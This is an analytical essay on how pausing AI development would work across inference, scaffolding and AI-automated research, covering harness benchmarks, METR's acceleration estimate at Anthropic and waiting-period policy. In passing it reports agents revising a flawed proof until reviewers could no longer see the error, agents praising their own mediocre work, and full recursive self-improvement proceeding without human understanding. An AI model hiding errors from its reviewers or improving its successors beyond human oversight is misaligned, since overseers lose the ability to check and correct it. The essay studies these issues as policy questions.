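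Delay limits some uses even when the cost is acceptable. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and that its predecessor takes about 75. Such delays may be fine for work left overnight, but not for a customer waiting on the phone. Parallel attempts shorten the wait only if the task does not depend on a long series of steps.

### A fixed stock of chips

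Even a developer willing to pay would soon run short of chips. In 2024 OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on research compute as on running models for users. If it had stopped all research and used those chips to run models for users instead, inference compute would have risen less than fourfold, but making up for one year without larger training runs would take six to ten times as much compute per answer.

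The number of chips may grow during a pause, and software can get more work out of each chip. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even the higher figure is less than sixfold, and new customers would use some of the capacity.

A developer could still give very large budgets to a small number of tasks. AISI found that hacking attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. That is too much for routine questions but little to spend on finding a serious security flaw or a better training method. Returns eventually fall here too. As the budget grows, the cost per success first drops because more attempts succeed, then rises because extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

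Villalobos and Atkinson expected developers to sell versions of their models that are cheap to run and keep more expensive ones for their own use or for a few customers. During a pretraining pause, more computing at answer time would therefore probably help the average user little, but it could help a developer's own research a lot.

### What would a pause on inference stop?

Developers cannot stop inference without switching off their products, so a pause would have to cap it instead. The effect would depend on whether the cap applied to each answer, to the company's total or to certain uses.

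A limit on tokens per answer would mainly affect long tasks, and users could easily evade it by asking for a summary of the work so far and pasting it into a new request. Software that shortens long attempts already does something similar. Separate attempts are even easier to spread across requests.

A limit on total inference would be harder to evade but would also restrict existing services. If customer numbers kept growing, each customer would get less. The developer could also serve fewer customers and keep more of its allowance for research, and the limit would then harm the public without slowing development much.

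A limit only on companies' internal use of inference compute would be better targeted. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the consequences of inference scaling depend on whether the compute mainly improves deployed systems or is used for training inside the company. A model can use a lot of compute to produce good answers, and the developer can then train it to give answers of that quality more quickly. The improved model can produce still better answers, and the process repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, by training on the results of its own searches.

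If the loop works for general-purpose models, extra inference brings lasting improvements in the model as well as better individual answers. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that developers have completed the loop, but thinks the conditions for it are in place, since inference is getting cheaper and developers favour small models that are cheap to run. The loop should work best where a checker can keep wrong answers out of the training data.

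These uses are hard to tell apart. In the reinforcement learning example from Mechanize, a model's attempts at a single task come to 32 million tokens. To someone who sees only the chips, generating those attempts could look much like serving a group of customers with long programming jobs. The difference appears afterwards, when the developer uses the attempts' scores to change the model's weights. Automated researchers are even harder to identify, because an agent fixing training code does much the same work as one fixing a customer's billing system.

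Sorting requests by account would be simpler than sorting them by purpose, because a company knows which requests come from its own staff. OpenAI's September pause covered internal inference on its most capable models, but agents kept testing the company's security during it, so even this broad halt needed an exception based on purpose. A longer limit would need more exceptions, for safety research and for the automated monitoring that OpenAI now requires.

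Account records would also not show research moved outside the company. A developer could pay a contractor to run the same experiments through an ordinary customer account, or save answers written for real customers and train on them later. To catch either practice, inspectors would need to know where the developer's training data came from and who was paying for the largest customer accounts.

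## What do tools and agent software add to an unchanged model?

Scaffolding can double or triple a model's score if the simpler set-up lacked something the model needed, such as a record of its own earlier reasoning. Once a model has a decent basic set-up, more elaborate software usually adds at most a few points, unless it also uses far more inference compute. The next model often makes the extra software unnecessary, so a pause on new models would make these gains last longer. The developer alone could not stop this work, because anyone with access to the model can do it.

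### The parts of a harness

Engineers call a particular piece of scaffolding a harness. The simplest kind, known as ReAct, carries out each action the model proposes and returns the result to the model until it signals that it has finished.

Tools determine which actions a model can take. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal programming harness, provides only a command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, adds separate tools for searching and editing files. Tools can also change how a model approaches a problem. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about geometric tilings that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to answer by pure theory. Agents built on the same model, working in a harness with stored files and long coding sessions, turned the question into a logic puzzle that a standard program could solve.

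Long tasks can outgrow the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. The harness can summarise the earlier part ("compaction"), delete the oldest messages, or hand the work to a fresh copy of the model with a note on progress. Each method loses information that may matter later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes keeping the full log outside the window, so the harness can fetch old passages when the model needs them.

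A harness can also make the model plan before it acts. In Triframe, a harness built by the evaluator METR, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the top-rated action.

Teams of agents divide a job among copies of a model that each have different instructions. One reason is that models are poor critics of their own work. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise what they had made even when it was plainly mediocre, and that it was much easier to make a separate checker sceptical than to make an agent criticise itself.

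### One task with and without a team

An engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build an application for making retro video games, with a level editor and a mode for testing the game. A single agent produced an application that looked right at first. The engineer could put characters in a level, but they didn't respond to the controls because the code linking them to the game was broken.

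The engineer then gave the same one-sentence request to a team of three agents. A planner expanded it into 16 features, to be built in ten rounds. Before each round, the agent writing the code and the agent checking it agreed on what would count as done. For the third round they listed 27 criteria. The checker then clicked through the running application as a user would and sent back a list of bugs. This time the engineer could play the game, but got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

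The team cost over 20 times as much as the single agent, and it is unclear how well one agent would have done with that budget. The person who judged the results had also built the harness. The example is therefore better evidence of how a team catches errors than of how much a team improves the results.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games using ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent using the Provider Adapter harness.

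The harnesses differed in what they kept from Astra's earlier steps. Astra reasons privately before each action, and the Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes down. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it gets long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier trial of these two features with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

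Extra inference cannot explain these gains. Astra's best run on the Provider Adapter cost about $18,800, which was about $7,300 less than its best run on the Standard harness. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter.

The model also contributed to the result, although the title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* implies that the harness deserves all the credit. Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness, so most of the rise to 62.7 came from a better model. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The Standard harness removed that reasoning, which Astra had learned to rely on, so the second score looks more like a restored ability than an added one.

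An outside harness may be able to do as much. Strands Agents says its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from the listed 30.16 per cent to 99.95 per cent. This is the vendor's own claim, so I would not put much weight on it without an independent test.

### When a better harness adds little

METR (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, would lengthen the time horizons it had measured with simpler harnesses, and found no statistically significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat a plain ReAct loop in 50.7 per cent of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent for GPT-5. The companies built these products for people who check in on the work, but METR ran them unattended, and GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering further help when there was no user to respond.

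Running the same system twice also gives different results, and most comparisons ignore this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Switching harness typically changed the outcome on 13 per cent of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same system. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 with only mini-SWE-agent's command line, 36 or 37 with Claude Code, and 38 with OpenCode, an open-source harness.

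The few large differences depended on which model was paired with which agent software. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one harness, all tested with the same model. The later releases did not score significantly higher, and they used nearly twice as many tokens. The study covers only one harness, but it is the most direct evidence here of how fast scaffolding improves results when the model stays fixed.

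Other programming studies have similar results. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points between three harnesses, although one used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on long chains of coding requests, and none of three alternative harnesses raised any model's pass rate.

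Harnesses matter more when the model is constrained. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context, roughly a tenth of what Claude Haiku 4.5 can read. Software that shortened old tool results and intervened when the model stalled or repeated itself raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

The largest difference in a controlled study comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which used general office-style tasks involving web searches and files. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, or 14 if we count attempts spoiled by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. But the simplest harness had a different web tool from the other two. Starace had also switched off the models' reasoning, so the planning harnesses may have made up for some of the missing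 reasoning.

### Systems built on existing models

Some outside systems have gained much more, mostly by using more inference compute. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Johan Land, an independent researcher, built for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the autumn of 2025. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. In some attempts they work from text, in some from pictures, and in others they write a program to solve the puzzle. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts and choose two answers, as the test allows.

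The system scored 72.9 per cent at $38.99 a task, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90. The system therefore scored 20 points higher at about 20 times the cost, although failed requests added to its cost. On the public puzzles, the system with its judges solved seven more of the 167 test grids than it would have with a majority vote, a gain of about four points. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from making many varied attempts, a form of repeated sampling.

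Google's AI co-mathematician divides a research question among parallel workstreams. Each has a coordinator that calls on agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof, and other agents review the drafts. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath test, the system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, its base model, scored 19 per cent.

Google did no special training for the co-mathematician, but the comparison with the base model is uneven. The base model had a token limit, while the co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem, no token limit and access to Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system. The 29-point gain therefore reflects a combination of better organisation, better tools and more computing. Zheng and colleagues also found faults that a lone model wouldn't have. Agents sometimes revised a flawed proof until the reviewers could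 no longer see the error, or got stuck in endless rounds of rejection and revision.

| Source | Model and test | Simpler set-up | Fuller set-up | More inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | No; it cost less |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | No; a sixth of the output tokens |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hard repair tasks | 37 solved | 36 to 38 solved | Varied by harness |
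| Land | GPT-5.2 alone, then three companies' models together, ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 72.9% | Yes; about 20 times the cost |
| Zheng and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% | 48% | Yes; no token limit |

### Does the next model absorb the gains?

Anthropic has seen this happen with its own harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers added fresh starts. Opus 4.5 did not do this, and Anthropic called the fresh starts "dead weight". When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer behind the game maker also stopped dividing the work into rounds. Land expects the same to happen with the ARC system, and noted that new models had already narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost.

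But a better model can also give scaffolding new uses. The checking agent still helped with work near the limit of Opus 4.6's ability, though it became unnecessary for work the model could do reliably alone. Anthropic's newer harness lets a model manage several workspaces at once, which the company says earlier models could not have done. Starace found that the strongest Claude model gained the most from the harness on the harder tasks, despite having predicted that stronger models would depend on it less.

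The safety worry is that a developer tests a model with the scaffolding available at release, and someone later builds better scaffolding. Changing two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, so its first score greatly understated what it could do there. The AI co-mathematician solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, so the gains go beyond doing familiar tasks more reliably.

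Evaluators can allow for this with a safety margin. METR treats its measured time horizons as lower bounds, and when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it also considered an aggressive six-month projection of the trend. It judged that further development over that period would pose low risk if trends held. Such a margin should also cover modest improvements in scaffolding. But METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements about how fully the tests had drawn out the model's abilities.

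Both positions seem right to me, but a pause changes which one matters more. The gains are temporary because a better model usually arrives within months. If developers stop releasing new models, nothing replaces the scaffolding, and outsiders have longer to improve it. I expect little improvement in programming, where the harnesses are mature and a command line already provides most of the benefit. Fields with less developed software, such as research mathematics, probably have more to gain, though each field may get a single jump followed by much slower progress.

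### Why this is the hardest dimension to pause

Two outsiders, Land and the firm Poetiq, built systems without needing the models' weights. Land built a leading system alone in a few months, with AI tools writing much of the code, and then published it. Poetiq built a system around Gemini 3 Pro that scored 54.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1 per cent at more than twice the cost per task.

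Scaffolding also requires no large training run that an inspector could look for. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to Liu and Han. Even a short script that prompts a model repeatedly until the tests pass is scaffolding, so a ban would have to cover much ordinary programming.

Models can now write some of this software themselves. ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Preventing this would mean taking away the ability to run code, which many paying customers need.

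### What a developer can still control

A developer that keeps its weights private controls the interface through which outsiders use the model. It can close accounts, limit how many requests a customer makes or remove features. Land's project shows the kind of effect this could have, although OpenAI was not trying to slow it. ARC Prize ran the official test in an OpenAI mode that stores no customer data, which disabled tool calls. The system could therefore no longer test and correct its programs as it went, and Land gives this as one reason it scored about three points lower than on the public puzzles. In the public run, 84 per cent of requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors.

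A developer could also withhold retained reasoning and compaction. Outside engineers can write their own software to summarise a conversation, but they can't restore private reasoning that the developer never shows them. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the loss in performance could be large on some tasks. Withholding these features would also make the developer's ordinary products worse, unless the developer restricted only certain customers.

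Hosting the harness gives the developer more control. With its Managed Agents service, Anthropic runs the agent loop and keeps the session log, so it could limit which tools an agent uses or stop a session. Customers who object can run their own harness and send the model ordinary requests, unless Anthropic blocks that too.

One company's restrictions would still have a limited effect. Land's system already combined models from three developers, and an engineer who lost access to one could use the others more. An open-weight model has no interface for its developer to restrict.

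## Can AI's work on its own successors be slowed?

Developers can slow AI's work on its successors by temporarily keeping their newest models out of it. The waiting periods proposed in 2026 would do that, but human researchers and older models would continue the work. The effect would therefore be small unless the wait was long or each new model was a much better researcher than the last. At Anthropic, where outsiders have looked most closely, AI's help probably accounts for about 40 per cent of the current pace of progress, with a wide margin of error.

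### From routine help to full automation

A developer's current model can write code, run experiments, build training environments and rewrite the low-level programs that control the chips. If a rewritten program does the same training with 10 per cent less chip time, the developer can run about 11 per cent more experiments on the same chips. Some of those experiments may lead to a model that is better at finding such savings.

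AI can play a small or large part in this loop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's November essay on this range. At the low end, AI companies have for years used models to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the high end is what Amodei calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously.

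Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only for that far end, while Amodei now uses it for the whole range. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

The effect of barring AI models from research depends on how much of a company's research they do. If they only help with coding, the company's full staff of researchers can continue the work more slowly, but if they do nearly all the research, the ban stops nearly all of it.

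### How much faster does AI make the research?

Most of the published figures come from the developers. Only the last row of this table comes from an outside organisation, METR, which had to use Anthropic's data to produce it.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level, in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
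| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, with its own models doing the rating |
| Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times, by October 2026 | Staff, mainly in informal polls |
| Growth of benchmark scores | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR |

Writing eight times as much code doesn't make researchers eight times as productive, because they also have to choose experiments and interpret the results. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on a researcher's output using several economic models of how coding combines with other work. He assumed that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his assumption about the usefulness of code is doubtful, since AI may write longer programs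 for the same job or code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Even a large gain in each researcher's productivity can have a much smaller effect on overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before METR's November findings, estimates that faster engineering had made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The effect is small because engineering is only one part of research labour, research also depends on computing for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress. In May, Todd likewise thought that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

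Newer evidence points to a bigger effect. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

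The estimate of 1.9 in the table uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in work that is harder to measure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

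Much of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models. Kinniment and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, examined public models two weeks later and warned that the relevant skills were becoming harder to measure.

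METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If better algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of progress and nothing else sped up, they must have improved 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress now runs at twice its old rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it the pace would fall from 2 to 1.2, a drop of 40 per cent. The drop would be 18 per cent if progress is running at 1.3 times the old rate, and 53 per cent at 3 times. These figures assume that the company would not reorganise its work to make up for the loss.

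Readers can't check some of this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

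That argument is reasonable, but it means outsiders must rely on METR's judgement because they can't see much of the data. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic makes that judgement easier to trust. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence. In November, it said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

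AI that speeds up research still relies on people. Anthropic staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own assessment, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and over half of the system's successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range had needed human intervention.

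*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) independently found a similar limit. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the results are consistent with AI systems being better at carrying out research than at judging its quality.

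Judgement may not remain a human job for long. Todd has since extrapolated Anthropic's figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection extends a trend of only a few months, and Anthropic's own models help produce the measurements. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate. But if the trend continues, restricting AI systems that do research will hold back far more progress in a year than it would today.

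### Could the loop run on a fixed stock of chips?

Limits on new chips won't stop AI from improving its successors if better software alone can sustain the process. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that this is plausible once AI can do every task in AI research. A developer could then run many more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, which would sharply speed up progress. It is harder to tell whether progress would keep accelerating.

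Two forces pull in opposite directions. Better software makes AI researchers more numerous or more capable, but each discovery also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Economists often describe this with an equation like the earlier one for algorithmic efficiency, A, but with total research effort, R, in place of experimental computing:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the developer can run about twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

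growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. We can estimate which is larger from past growth rates. When software and research effort both grow steadily, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency had been doubling about every six months and find that research effort had probably grown more slowly, which would put the ratio above 1.

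Suppose research effort had been doubling once a year. The ratio would be 2, which fits λ = 1 and β = 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 30 per cent less time than the one before. If the first took six months, five doublings would take 17 months, compared with 30 months at a constant rate. Swapping the two values would make each doubling take about 40 per cent longer than the last, and the fifth would take two years.

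The most common objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A hundred times as many researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips. Economists use the "elasticity of substitution" to measure how easily one input can replace another. A value above 1 means that labour can replace computing fairly well. A value near 0 means that the two have to grow together, much as a restaurant with one oven gains little by hiring more cooks.

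Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number from data on four AI developers between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, while their other model gave a value close to 0. The second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, so a developer needs more computing each year just to run the same number of experiments.

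The difference matters a great deal. Write L for research labour and K for computing, give them equal weight, and let σ be the elasticity. Research output is then

output = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With σ at 2.6, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 35 if the number of chips stays fixed. As σ approaches 0, the same increase adds almost nothing. Data from four companies cannot show which value is closer to the truth, particularly because none of the companies had anything like automated researchers in the years the data cover.

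Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. Developers could also shorten training runs, which might otherwise delay each new generation by months. The point about experiments holds well for ideas that researchers can test in small models, but less well if some of the best ideas show their value only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' work on the Transformer suggests. The reply weakens the case that a fixed stock of chips would slow progress, but does not refute it.

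In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that the usual models let any amount of research happen at once if there are enough researchers, even though some steps have to wait for others. If a ten-week project includes two weeks of work that must happen in order, unlimited help with the other eight weeks can make it at most five times as fast. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a sequence of dependent steps.

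Large numbers of AIs doing research would also have to avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that two physicists who thought differently, such as Einstein and Bohr, might have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. But copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and results immediately. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large one-time gain in how many researchers can work together. After that, progress would depend partly on better tools for coordinating them, such as Anthropic's software for teams of agents.

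Trammell distinguishes three possible outcomes. If coordination tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the loop accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, the loop still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve more slowly than the technology as a whole, automation may raise the rate of progress without making that rate increase indefinitely.

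Nobody has measured which outcome is most likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. The experiment would have to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find as the work goes on.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would seriously hold back Anthropic in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment. The finding also applies to a company that keeps adding chips. Anthropic's pace may have doubled without faster growth in training compute, but this doesn't show that it could keep up that pace if training compute stopped growing.

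Software progress could probably continue for some time without more chips, and it may speed up once AI does most of the research. The evidence is too thin to say that this acceleration would sustain itself. Relying only on limits on new chips to slow AI's work on its successors would therefore be risky. Limits on how companies use AI in research would act more directly.

### How a waiting period works

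Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new model in capability research. Amodei proposes a law that would impose an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on the whole industry and let a government agency extend it substantially.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Lifland, whose group favours a much longer pause, still thinks the experiment is useful practice.

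A wait costs less time than its length suggests, because it restricts only the new model and research continues with older ones. The developer loses only the extra help that the new model would have given:

delay = length of wait × (1 − pace with old model / pace with new model)

Suppose progress runs at twice its historical rate with the old model and would run at 2.2 times its historical rate with the new one. A 14-day wait would set the company back by about 1.3 days, and a 75-day wait by about seven. If the new model would instead raise the pace from 2 to 4 times the historical rate, the same waits would set the company back by seven days and just over five weeks.

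Waiting periods therefore slow progress least now, while each model improves moderately on the last, and would slow it more if AIs that do research began to improve quickly. Delays also add up over several generations of models. Lifland's modelling suggests that the 60- to 90-day version would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming, generously, that it applied to every small improvement.

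That assumption matters because Amodei's proposed rule covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could release a series of small internal updates and argue that none of them was significant. Ten updates that each make a model 5 per cent better at research would together make it about 63 per cent better. An agency could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that had completed its wait, instead of with the previous update.

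It would also have to specify when the wait begins. Developers test partly trained versions of a model, and post-training may continue for months after pretraining ends. If the wait began with an early version, it could be over before the developer had a model it wanted to use. If it began only at the end of training, researchers might use the unfinished model before then. Safety testing may keep a new model away from most researchers for some weeks anyway, in which case a 14-day wait that overlapped with the testing would add little or no delay.

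In reinforcement learning, a model produces the attempts from which it learns, so in a sense it is already helping to make its own next version. A rule about "future" models would probably not stop this, and post-training of the new model could continue throughout the wait. If the rule were read strictly enough to stop it, a limit on using AI systems as researchers would become a pause on post-training.

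### Who decides what counts as safety research?

A waiting period that applies only to capability research leaves the new model free to work on safety and security. This exemption makes sense because a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in the company's defences or signs of deception in other models. If the waiting period covered this work too, people might have to rely on weaker tools. Anthropic says that postponing its pretraining run helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

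However, much research advances both safety and capabilities. Training on human ratings can make a model follow instructions more reliably, which is a safety aim, but it also turned awkward text predictors into useful assistants. A grader that catches cheating in a training environment stops the model from learning to cheat and also makes reinforcement learning work better. Monitoring agents with less compute frees chips for more experiments.

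Under a voluntary commitment, the company decides whether such work counts as safety research. Honest staff could still get this wrong, because a researcher who believes a project will make models safer has good reason to call it safety research, even if it also makes the next model more capable. With only 14 days at stake, a team could also do its safety projects first and lose almost nothing.

Embedded evaluators would partly solve this problem, because they could look at what the new model was doing and challenge a doubtful label. McCandlish argues more broadly that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture of what is happening inside a company. METR's assessment supports that claim, because access to unreleased models changed METR's estimate. But the assessment also shows that a company can let reviewers see the evidence while keeping most of it from the public. If an evaluator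 reported that Anthropic had kept its promise, outsiders would have little means of checking.

Amodei's proposed law would allow an agency to lengthen the wait, and the same agency could define the exemption. The agency might do better to base the exemption on how the new model's work is used than on why someone commissioned it. The developer could let the model examine security systems or test other models, but keep the code and data it produces out of any training run until the wait was over. Records of code changes and training data would make much of this possible to check. Ideas are harder to trace, because a researcher could read the new model's analysis of a safety problem and use what they learned in a capability experiment the next day, with an older model writing the code.

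## If one dimension is held back, how much does overall progress slow?

Holding back one dimension usually slows overall progress much less than cutting all research compute at once. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will set later milestones back by two or three days, while a 14-day waiting period for every new model would set them back by a few weeks. In a related model, a tenfold cut in all research compute makes progress about six times slower. These estimates depend heavily on how far AI labour can replace chips, which nobody has measured well.

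### When research compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues, who work at MIT, at METR and independently, built the simplest of the models. Their paper forecasts how time horizons would change if research compute grew more slowly for ordinary economic reasons, and it recommends no policy. Epoch AI had argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that investors would hesitate to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before seeing returns, and that larger projects would take longer to turn into products.

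The derivation starts from the earlier equation for algorithmic efficiency, growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β, in which experimental compute E is the only input. For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant. More experiments push it up at λ times the growth rate of E, and harder ideas pull it down at β times the growth rate of A. These balance when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

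While compute grows as fast as it has in recent years, A gets halfway to this balance within months.

The next step is from algorithms to time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues treat the time horizon Y as a power of effective compute, which is A multiplied by training compute C. They infer this from the fact that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The growth rates of A and C add up, and a constant γ converts the sum into growth of the horizon:

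growth of Y = γ × [growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E]

If the developer always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, g. Then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The growth rate of time horizons is a constant multiplied by g, the growth rate of compute, so halving g halves the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. These values give a constant of about 0.89, which means time horizons grow almost as fast as compute.
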